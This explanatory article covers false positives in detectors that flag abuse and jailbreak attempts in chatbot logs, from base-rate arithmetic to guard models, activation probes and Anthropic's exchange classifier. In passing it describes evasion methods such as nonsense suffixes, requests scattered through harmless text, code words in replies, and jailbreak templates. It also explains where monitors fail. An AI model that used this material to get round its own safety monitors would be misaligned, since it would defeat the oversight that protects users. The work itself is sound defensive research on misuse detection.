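# False positives when detecting abusive users and jailbreak attempts in chat logs

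## What is a false positive here, and why can a small rate catch many innocent users?

Companies that run AI chatbots use software called detectors to scan conversations for misuse, because there are too many for staff to read. A detector reads what users write, and often the chatbot's replies, and flags whatever looks suspect. A false positive is a flag on something that broke no rule, as when a medical test finds an illness in a healthy patient. The consequences can range from a refusal that the user gets past by rephrasing to the loss of an account that the user needs for work.

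The number of false positives depends on how good the detector is and how many innocent people it screens. When nearly everyone is innocent, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred can still flag many more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

### Abuse of the model and attempts to get round its rules

Detectors look for two kinds of conduct that are easy to confuse. An abusive message insults, threatens or degrades the chatbot or a person. A jailbreak attempt is a message or series of messages meant to make the chatbot produce something its safety rules forbid, whether or not it works. A user who swears at a chatbot for ruining a spreadsheet is being abusive but isn't seeking anything forbidden, and a jailbreak attempt can be polite throughout.

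Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, bans both abuse of its models and jailbreaking in its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12. The ban on "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty toward its models is the last item in a list that otherwise concerns harm to people, such as bullying and the promotion of self-harm. The policy lists jailbreaking separately, under abuse of the platform, and prohibits it only "without prior authorization". The company has described the abuse rule as one for extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). A detector of rude messages therefore finds only possible violations, most of which the rule was not meant to cover.

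In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) measured how little the two kinds of conduct overlap in practice. They used *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a public collection of one million conversations between about 210,000 users and 25 language models. For the about 1.5 million user messages in English, they compared a list of word patterns (insults, threats, stock jailbreak phrases) with the labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier included in the data. Agreement between the word list and the classifier's harassment and hate labels was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about a tenth of the messages that the word list caught also carried one of those labels.

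The classifier missed jailbreak phrases because they contain no toxic language. Much of what it did catch was toxic but not aimed at the chatbot, such as requests for racist jokes. Zeng and colleagues examined 223 messages that were labeled as harassment or hate but that the word list had missed, and found that 8.1% were directed at the assistant. They treat plain requests for harmful content as a separate category from hostility and coercion, which is sensible because a person can ask for something forbidden without trickery or rudeness.

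Training data show the same split. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) published *ToxicChat*, a set of 10,166 user prompts from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, with separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaking. They trained a classifier on six older toxicity datasets combined, and it recognised 37.2% of the toxic prompts but 5.1% of the jailbreak prompts.

Testers also often use *WildChat*, a collection of a million real conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to keep the transcripts. A newer release, with 4.8 million in its name, is much larger, but its later months contain huge spikes of traffic that is not conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore analyses only data from before September 2024. A false-positive rate measured on the newest part of WildChat would partly reflect this other traffic.

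### What the detector judges, and what happens to the user

A detector can judge a single message, a whole conversation, or an account over weeks of use. The same flags give different rates depending on the unit. In Zeng and colleagues' data, at least one of the two detectors flagged 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations. An account with hundreds of conversations gives a detector hundreds of chances to wrongly flag its owner.

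The consequences of a false positive vary far more than the units do. Most of the examples here come from Anthropic's published rules, and they can be ordered from mild to harsh.

In mild cases, the chatbot refuses and the user can rephrase or move on. It is slightly worse when a safeguard separate from the chatbot blocks the reply, sometimes partway through. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have violated the policy, so the number of blocks does not show how many users broke it.

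A false positive can also send a user to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes automatic checks on every request to its Claude Fable models. Requests that look like offensive hacking, much of the biology that could be used for good or harm, or certain kinds of AI development go to a less capable model, and the conversation stays there until the user switches back. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no substitute answer. The checks also read files, search results and stored memory, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a block. Anthropic calls these safeguards intentionally broad and acknowledges false positives. It also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including biology requests, so a biologist may pay for a request that was wrongly blocked.

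Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* explains that the company may temporarily make its detectors more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, then lower the sensitivity after a period without violations. This is a mild consequence for a real offender, but if a user's earlier flags were all mistakes, the more sensitive filter makes another mistake more likely.

Conversation termination stops the user from sending more messages in a conversation but leaves the account open. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes it as a last resort for the model after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed. The user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message to branch off from the closed one.

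The harshest step is a ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says the reasons for a ban include repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported country. Ban figures can therefore include people whom no misuse detector flagged. A banned user can still log in to export data and can appeal. A ban that the company reverses on appeal is called an overturn.

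Companies do not have to apply these measures in order of severity. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it reserves the right to warn users or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. But flagging a message, ending a conversation and banning an account by mistake are separate errors with separate rates, so the rate for one cannot be used as the rate for another.

### Four outcomes and four rates

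Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a score is flagged. This makes the detector a yes-or-no test with four possible outcomes.

| | Real attack or abuse | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| No flag | False negative (FN), a miss | True negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that the detector flags.
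- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real attacks or abuse that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct.
- Flag rate = (TP + FP) / all items, the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly.

People confuse the FPR and precision more often than any other pair of metrics. An FPR of 1% means that the detector flags 1% of innocent items, not that 1% of flagged items are innocent. The innocent share of flagged items is one minus the precision, and it can be 5% or 95% at the same FPR.

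A flag rate doesn't show whether the flags were correct, but it does limit how high the FPR can be. False flags cannot outnumber all flags, so if attacks are rare and a service flags 1% of its traffic, its FPR can't be much above 1%.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent people. Calibration means choosing the threshold on sample data so that the FPR meets a target. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to score a set of benign prompts and place the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it. One of its set-ups used 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions, so the ten highest-scoring prompts fix the threshold for a 5% target, and only two fix it for a 1% target. The target also holds only for traffic that resembles the sample. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on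 curated prompts frequently produced FPRs above the target on real chats.

### When people disagree about the right label

All four rates assume that somebody knows which items were benign. For chat logs that is less settled than it sounds.

A message can contain an attack or a threat even though the user is doing nothing wrong, as when a teacher pastes a known jailbreak prompt and asks why it used to work, or a moderator asks the chatbot to classify a threatening letter. Zeng and colleagues used a strict rule under which a flag was correct only if users were speaking in their own voice, to the assistant. They counted flags on quotations, fiction, role-play, code, classification tasks and translations as false positives. By that standard, 61 of 74 jailbreak flags in their sample were correct, but only 9 of 78 flags for profanity and 1 of 76 for identity hate were. A service that treats role-play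 as a possible disguise for abuse would count some of these false positives as correct flags, so the same detector would have a higher measured precision.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify attempts that the chatbot refuses, since no harm follows but the user did try. *ToxicChat* labels the prompt, so a jailbreak prompt counts even if the chatbot refuses. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models debate whether the chatbot's reply breaks a written policy, so a refusal passes. If that system's verdicts are compared with *ToxicChat*'s labels, a refused jailbreak looks like a detector error, even though the two only define an attack differently. None of the many methods that Suleymanov and colleagues tried agreed with the *ToxicChat* labels on more than 77% of a sample of 270, and this mismatch may be part of the reason.

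Research on hijacked AI agents, meaning chatbots that use tools such as e-mail on a user's behalf, has the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) labelled failed attacks as negatives in training, then left them out of the main test and scored them separately. Scoring them separately is probably the honest way to handle a class that reasonable people would label differently.

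Authorised testing is even harder to identify. A security researcher with Anthropic's permission to jailbreak Claude types exactly what an attacker would type, and the permission is recorded in a contract or an access program, not in the chat log. No detector that reads only the conversation can get both cases right, so the operator has to supply information about the permission separately. The word "needless" in the abuse rule raises a similar difficulty, since a user's purpose may never appear in the text.

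A false positive rate therefore depends on the detection rule and on who labelled the data. Once the rule and labels are fixed, the number of false positives is the rate multiplied by the number of innocent cases.

### The base-rate calculation

If a service has 1,000,000 conversations and 1 in 1,000 is an attack, there are 1,000 attacks and 999,000 benign conversations. If the detector catches 90% of the attacks, 900 of its flags are correct. The number of incorrect flags depends on the FPR.

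| FPR | Benign conversations flagged | Attacks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 900 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 900 | 64% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector flags 55 innocent conversations for every attack, and at 1% it still flags 11. At 0.05%, or one benign conversation in 2,000, correct flags outnumber wrong ones, but more than a third of the flagged conversations are still innocent.

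Improving the detection rate barely raises precision. Catching all 1,000 attacks at an FPR of 1% would raise it from 8.3% to 9.1%.

Now suppose attacks are ten times as common, at 1 in 100, and the detector still catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign conversations. It catches 9,000 attacks and flags 9,900 benign conversations, so precision rises to 48%. Precision improved because there were more attacks to find, while the number of benign conversations flagged hardly changed. An innocent user's chance of being flagged was 1% in both cases, so precision is useful for deciding how far to trust a flag but not for measuring an innocent user's risk.

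Written out, with π for the share of attacks:

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × FPR)

Public chat collections give higher figures than 1 in 1,000. Lin and colleagues labelled 1.75% of their prompts as jailbreaks. After correcting for wrong flags, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.35% of user messages contained jailbreak phrases and 0.90% contained mistreatment of the assistant of any kind. Many of the jailbreak messages were copies, with 6,403 flags coming from 2,199 distinct texts. All of these chats date from 2023 and come from research demos, where many visitors were testing what they could make a model do. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their rates as typical of deployed services, and an ordinary service could easily have a much lower share.

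Because the true share of attacks is rarely known, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of shares. In its worked example, 1 in 1,000 interactions is an attack, and the detector stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99.9% of benign interactions alone, which gives a precision of 47.4%. According to the same paper, testers often use deliberately difficult benign cases, and the FPR on those may be higher than on everyday traffic, so using that FPR in the formula may underestimate precision.

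### Where the argument comes from

In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the same reasoning to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that the 1% who wrongly test positive far outnumber those who are sick.

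Axelsson's network was small, with a few tens of workstations producing a million log records a day. Each day there were two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If the detector catches both, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day, so two thirds of alarms are real. A rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, so about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson therefore concluded that the false alarm rate limits what such a system can do far more than the detection rate does.

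Axelsson worried about how false alarms would affect the security officer. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, and then ignore the real ones too. The danger is somewhat different on a chatbot service, where software can keep acting on every flag, however many are false, and the false alarms harm users.

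Researchers still publish evaluations that hide the effect. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied this share. They then tested their own detectors with more plausible shares. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scores a random attack higher than a random benign item about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one.

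The simple calculation leaves out how the mix of benign sessions affects precision. In that experiment, some benign sessions were "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks, and changing only their proportion moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. The FPR is an average over all benign sessions, so it depends on who uses the service. A service with many security professionals or crime novelists could have a much higher FPR than one where most people ask for recipes, even with the same detector and the same share of attackers.

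### When it is worth acting on a flag

A flag with low precision can still be useful if its mistakes do little harm. Airport scanners mostly stop harmless people, but few travellers mind opening a bag. Decision theory has a short rule for taking this harm into account, which *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out in general form.

Let p be the probability that a flagged item really is an attack. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against something benign, and C_FN the cost of letting an attack through. Correct decisions cost nothing, for simplicity. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

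p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The break-even point can be far from 50%. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate, because the loss from fraud would far outweigh the annoyance to a customer. "Intentionally broad" safeguards can follow the same logic if a miss might help somebody build a weapon and a false alarm means the user gets an answer from a slightly weaker model.

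How sure a detector needs to be depends on what happens to the user after a flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed attack does 20 units of harm, a wrong refusal 1 and a wrong ban 180. Refusing then makes sense once the probability of an attack passes 1/21, a little under 5%, but banning makes sense only above 180/200, or 90%. In the million-conversation example, 8.3% of flags from the detector with the 1% FPR are correct, which is enough to justify a refusal but not a ban. For the detector with the 0.05% FPR, 64% of flags are correct, which is still too low for a ban.

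The p in the rule has to be a real probability on the service's own traffic, and a detector's score often isn't. Elkan showed how to convert a probability when the share of positives changes and everything else stays the same. Suppose developers train a detector on equal numbers of attacks and benign messages, and it gives a message a 90% chance of being an attack, or odds of 9 to 1. On a service where 1 in 1,000 messages is an attack, the odds become 9 to 999, a chance of about 0.9%. An operator who banned the sender because of the original 90% score would almost certainly be banning an innocent person.

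The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. For a wrongful ban, a company might count a lost subscription while the user would count a lost livelihood, so they would set very different thresholds from the same evidence.

The harm from a miss also varies from one action to another. If the chatbot has already refused, that attack has failed and a ban can prevent only later ones, so the ban is worth less and its threshold rises further. If someone has spent weeks seeking help with a weapon, the later attempts may be the whole danger, and the threshold falls again. I would not expect one threshold to suit every kind of ban.

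Repeated flags make it more certain that a user is abusive only if each one adds new information. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions trigger a filter on Monday will trigger it again on Tuesday for the same reason, and five such flags are hardly better evidence than one. Even so, repetition is the usual way to gain certainty, and Anthropic lists repeated violations first among its reasons for a ban.

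## How do automatic detectors judge a single message or exchange?

Detectors differ in what their scores measure. Some count rude words, for example, and others measure how unusual the wording is. Neither score directly measures whether a message breaks a rule, so a benign message can score high, and each type of detector tends to make different mistakes.

### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

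The simplest detector is a word list, like the one Zeng and colleagues used. Its score is the number of matches, or just whether any word matched, so a quoted insult scores the same as a direct one.

A toxicity classifier replaces the list with a model trained on examples. *Optimus* (2025) describes Perspective API, a leading classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, as a multilingual model trained on comments from online forums. It scores each comment from 0 to 1. According to *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), a score of 0.7 means that about 7 in 10 readers would find the comment toxic. Researchers often use 0.5 as the threshold, so they flag some messages that nearly half of readers would consider fine.

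Perspective's definition of toxicity also fits a forum better than a chatbot. It covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion, but a private chat has no other people who might leave. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) lists forum comments that moderators had removed, with their Perspective scores. One comment, which scored 0.83, calls politicians stupid and says that people should get opportunities only on merit. An ordinary chatbot service is unlikely to have a rule against typing that complaint.

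Perspective has a separate score for severe toxicity, which leaves out "milder, potentially non-malicious uses of strong language", as *aiXamine* (2025) puts it. An operator who used that score would flag fewer annoyed customers but miss more real insults. Neither score detects politely worded hostility well. In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025), a study of a Chinese chatbot's replies to users, Perspective gave low scores to joking replies that upset people, because the words were inoffensive.

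### Perplexity filters

Some early automated attacks added a string of computer-generated nonsense to a forbidden request. Nonsense is easy to spot because a language model predicts it badly, and perplexity measures how badly:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and P is the probability the model gave each token, given the ones before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report in *Breaking the Assumptions* that the original filter worked best with a threshold near 1,000, because nearly 90% of the nonsense strings scored higher. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) added a version that measures short stretches separately, so that a long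 fluent prompt can't hide a short nonsense string.

Plenty of harmless text is also hard to predict. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, an older language model, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. A detector with a threshold of 1,000 would flag the sentence because of that one typo. The same typo would affect the score of a longer message less, but not if the detector scores short stretches separately. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may also cause many false positives.

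Perplexity filters are now mostly of historical interest. Pratap and colleagues tested one on jailbreak prompts written in ordinary, fluent language, and it caught nothing in 3,000 trials. If attackers on a service write fluently, any message the filter flags is probably innocent.

### Language models as judges

Judging what a message means takes a language model, and operators can use one in two ways. The first is to run a guard model, a separate language model trained to label messages or replies as safe or unsafe. It usually returns a label, sometimes with a category of harm. Some guard models also have a middle label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial". Qwen3Guard's strict mode treats that label as harmful, so choosing the mode is much like choosing a threshold.

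The alternative is to give an ordinary chat model the message with instructions for judging it. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) used a very short instruction to answer 0 for benign or 1 for harmful, without explanation. A yes-or-no answer leaves no threshold to adjust. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, but many messages then share the same score, so lowering the threshold by one point can flag many more messages at once and push the false-positive rate past its target.

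A general model's mistakes depend partly on how the instructions define the offence. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which studies language models that label online comments, reports an early instruction that included a reminder that addressing someone as "you" is not toxic in itself. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a validation step set doubtful cases aside, then reviewers rechecked 200 conversations between programmers that a language model had labelled toxic. They found that 7 were not toxic, including two in which a user was only impatient about an unresolved bug. This 3.5% is one minus the precision, although the paper calls it a false-positive rate.

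A message's topic also affects how often a detector wrongly flags it, because a harmless question about a dangerous topic can closely resemble a harmful one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify requests for help with cyberattacks. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened.

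### Do general models judge better than specialised filters?

Mariaccia and colleagues compared the two approaches on their own benchmark, BELLS. They collected 990 plain prompts, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and used known jailbreak techniques to make more than 5,000 further versions. In January and February 2025 they tested five specialised products and six general models on them. They concluded that general models do better and called this the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, after an older observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat tailor-made ones.

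| System | Type | Harmful prompts caught, asked plainly | Harmful prompts caught, in a jailbreak | FPR on plain benign prompts | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | General | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
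| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | Specialised | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's own summary table seems to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round. Its separate figures for each type of harm match the order used here.)

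The BELLS score adds a quarter of each detection rate to half of one minus the false positive rate (FPR). Every general model scored higher than every specialised product, mostly because of higher detection rates. The general models' FPRs ranged from 0.7% to 11.5% and the specialised products' from 0% to 18.9%, so a general model wouldn't necessarily flag benign users less often. LLM Guard flagged no benign prompts, but it also missed nearly every harmful question that the testers asked plainly.

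There are other reasons to be careful with the ranking. NeMo, the best of the specialised products, sends an elaborate instruction to GPT-3.5, so it is partly a general model itself. GPT-4 supplied the first round of labels for the test prompts, which Mariaccia and colleagues admit may have helped it slightly. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were built to recognise jailbreaks, so their failure on plain harmful questions is not surprising, though Mariaccia and colleagues argue that a real filter has to deal with both.

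The BELLS score also leaves out benign questions inside jailbreak templates because their status is considered ambiguous, so it misses the most interesting false positives. A blog post with the same title, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that most of the specialised products flagged anything in a jailbreak template, "even if you ask for the recipe for hot chocolate". If so, some of their success at catching jailbreaks came from recognising the template rather than assessing the request inside it.

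A successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers and counted a harmless request in a jailbreak template as benign. On these harmless prompts, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised jailbreak detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera's product caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues suggest that many specialised detectors rely on surface features of known attacks, whereas general models draw on a broader understanding of text.

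Few ordinary users put a recipe request inside a jailbreak template, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday traffic. Those who do may be curious, or may be testing the template before using it for something worse. A service could reasonably want to know about the second group, but banning people for the template alone would also punish the curious.

For ordinary content moderation, where the harmful request is undisguised, the newer results don't support the bitter lesson. The specialised filter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 benign ones, while the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%. The typical specialised filter was also about five times as fast. Specialised detectors were clearly ahead on prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that a chatbot reads. PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false positive rate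 of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the general models were told to check for harm, with no mention of injection, so a better instruction might narrow the gap.

Improvements in general models may reduce false positives more than they improve detection. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models, each pair from the same family, and in five of them the newer or larger model flagged fewer benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the disguised harmless prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and both caught about 77% of jailbreaks.

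The main objection to using a general model is its cost. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the computing bill, which matters a lot on a service that checks every query. The post had also suggested letting three models vote, which raised detection from 90% to 94% in a trial on 100 prompts. In response to the cost objection, the post argues that recent models are fairly cheap and that critical uses justify the expense. Companies with very large services have looked for cheaper methods.

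### Detectors that look inside the chatbot

As a chatbot processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to score, at each token, how likely the text is to be harmful. Because the chatbot computes its activations anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation.

The detector then has to combine the token scores into a single decision, and the method it uses has a large effect on false positives. Kramár and colleagues tested several methods on very long prompts that were mostly harmless code. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt flagged 0.5% of the benign prompts but missed 99% of the attacks, because the average diluted the scores of short harmful requests. Taking the highest value of a running average that favoured recent tokens cut the misses to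 under 2% but flagged 13.6% of the benign prompts, because a prompt of 900,000 tokens gives harmless passages many chances to score high. The design they selected uses a more elaborate probe and takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts and missed 3% of the attacks.

When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave a false positive on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack a weight of 5, and a false positive on a harmless security question a weight of 2. Protecting ordinary traffic makes sense because attacks are rare, but these weights put only a small penalty on flagging security professionals by mistake.

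A probe can outperform a general model when it has plenty of specialised training data. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI trained one on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from sessions in which an AI agent used tools. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general model. But on a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probe scored every token and Kimi K3 usually judged a whole session at once.

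This result contradicts the bitter lesson less than it seems to, because the probe learned from a language model's careful labels. That model worked through a long series of policy questions for each passage, which would be far too slow for live use, while Kimi K3 had to decide in a single call.

Another design uses gradients, which show how a small change to each of a model's internal weights would change its output. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs the user's prompt with a reply that agrees to help, then computes how the weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Jailbreak prompts produce similar patterns in certain safety-related weights, and safe prompts produce different ones. The score measures how closely a new prompt matches the jailbreak pattern. Using the open model Llama 2 without further training, GradSafe detected jailbreaks better than Llama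 Guard, a guard model that Meta had trained on a large dataset. False positives are probably more common when the underlying model is overcautious. If it tends to refuse harmless questions about poisons, those questions may produce much the same pattern as harmful ones.

### Reading the reply together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a system that combines a probe with a guard model. The system is named after its "constitution", a list of rules about what is harmful and what is allowed, which a language model follows to write the training data. These rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the system doesn't look for rudeness or abuse, and most of its false positives are likely to involve scientific topics.

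Anthropic's previous system checked the prompt with one classifier and the reply with another, which was not given the prompt. Attackers exploited this gap by scattering the pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text, which disguised the prompt, or by getting the chatbot to use code words, which disguised the reply.

The replacement is an exchange classifier, which reads the reply along with the prompt that produced it. The same reply can be harmless or dangerous depending on the prompt. "Heat it gently until it thickens, then strain it" is fine after a question about custard but could be dangerous after a question about explosives. A classifier that reads only the reply has to treat both cases alike, so it must either miss the dangerous reply or flag the custard recipe by mistake.

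The exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone. If the prompt looks alarming enough, the system blocks it before a harmless reply could show that the question was innocent. Otherwise, the classifier checks the reply in batches as the chatbot writes it. A flag on any batch stops the rest of the reply, so a long reply gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake.

To test the change, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on most of a set of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts against the old design, and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is roughly half the first, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison. Anthropic had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in the WildChat collection, so the lower rate didn't come from being stricter on ordinary chats. The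 exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

### How the probe scores a token

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a probe that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. At token t, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

ψₜ is the list of the chatbot's activations at that token, taken from all its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in W, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns this total, called a logit, into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, +3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%. For a medium-sized open model, the calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

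One odd token can cause trouble here. Suppose a harmless sentence about gardening contains the name of a pesticide, and the probe gives that token a logit of +8 and the 15 tokens before it −4 each. Judged alone, the token has a 99.97% probability of being harmful. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore replace each logit with the average of the latest 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

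In the gardening example, the average is (8 − 60)/16 = −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 4%, so the single high-scoring token has almost no effect. A weapons recipe would score high for many tokens in a row, which would raise the average. In tests, averaging over about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

When the system is running, it keeps a single running average for each conversation, because storing the last 16 logits is inconvenient. It mixes each new logit into that average, so older tokens gradually count for less. The more weight the newest logit gets, the more one odd token can change the average. With a weight of about 12%, the average in the gardening example is −2.6, or a probability of 7%. With a weight of 50%, as in the running average that Kramár and colleagues tested, it is +2, or 88%, and the gardener is probably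 flagged.

### How training discourages false alarms

The other safeguard against odd tokens is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Each training exchange has one label, y, which is 1 if the exchange as a whole is harmful and 0 if it isn't. But the probe has to score every token, and the first half of a harmful exchange may be innocent.

If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score harmless openings as fairly suspicious. Suppose two training conversations begin with the same ten harmless sentences, and only one goes on to ask for a weapon. The same opening would be labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other, so the probe would minimise its loss by giving every conversation that opens this way a 50% probability of being harmful.

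Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the tokens:

loss = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that is small when the probability is close to the label and large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The weights wₜ come from a softmax, so they add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's score is highest. The setting τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1. In a harmful exchange, the innocent opening now gets almost no weight because its score is low, so the probe can score it as innocent with almost no penalty.

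In a harmless exchange, the same softmax weighting concentrates the training penalty on false alarms. Suppose 99 of 100 positions have an averaged logit of −4 and one has +3. The high position gets about 92% of the total weight, compared with 1% if all positions counted equally, because e³ is about 20 and the exponentials of the other 99 logits add up to less than 2. Training therefore mainly lowers that one score, which suits a system in which a single high score is enough to interrupt a reply.

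Averaging dilutes peaks on odd tokens, while the weighted loss trains the probe to produce fewer of them. When Cunningham and colleagues removed either one, more attacks got through at the same refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, and removing both let through even more. Because the test held the refusal rate constant, it shows that the changes improve detection but doesn't directly measure how many false alarms each one prevents.

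Even with both changes, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block anything by itself.

### What happens when the probe is suspicious

An exchange that scores above the probe's threshold goes to a larger classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

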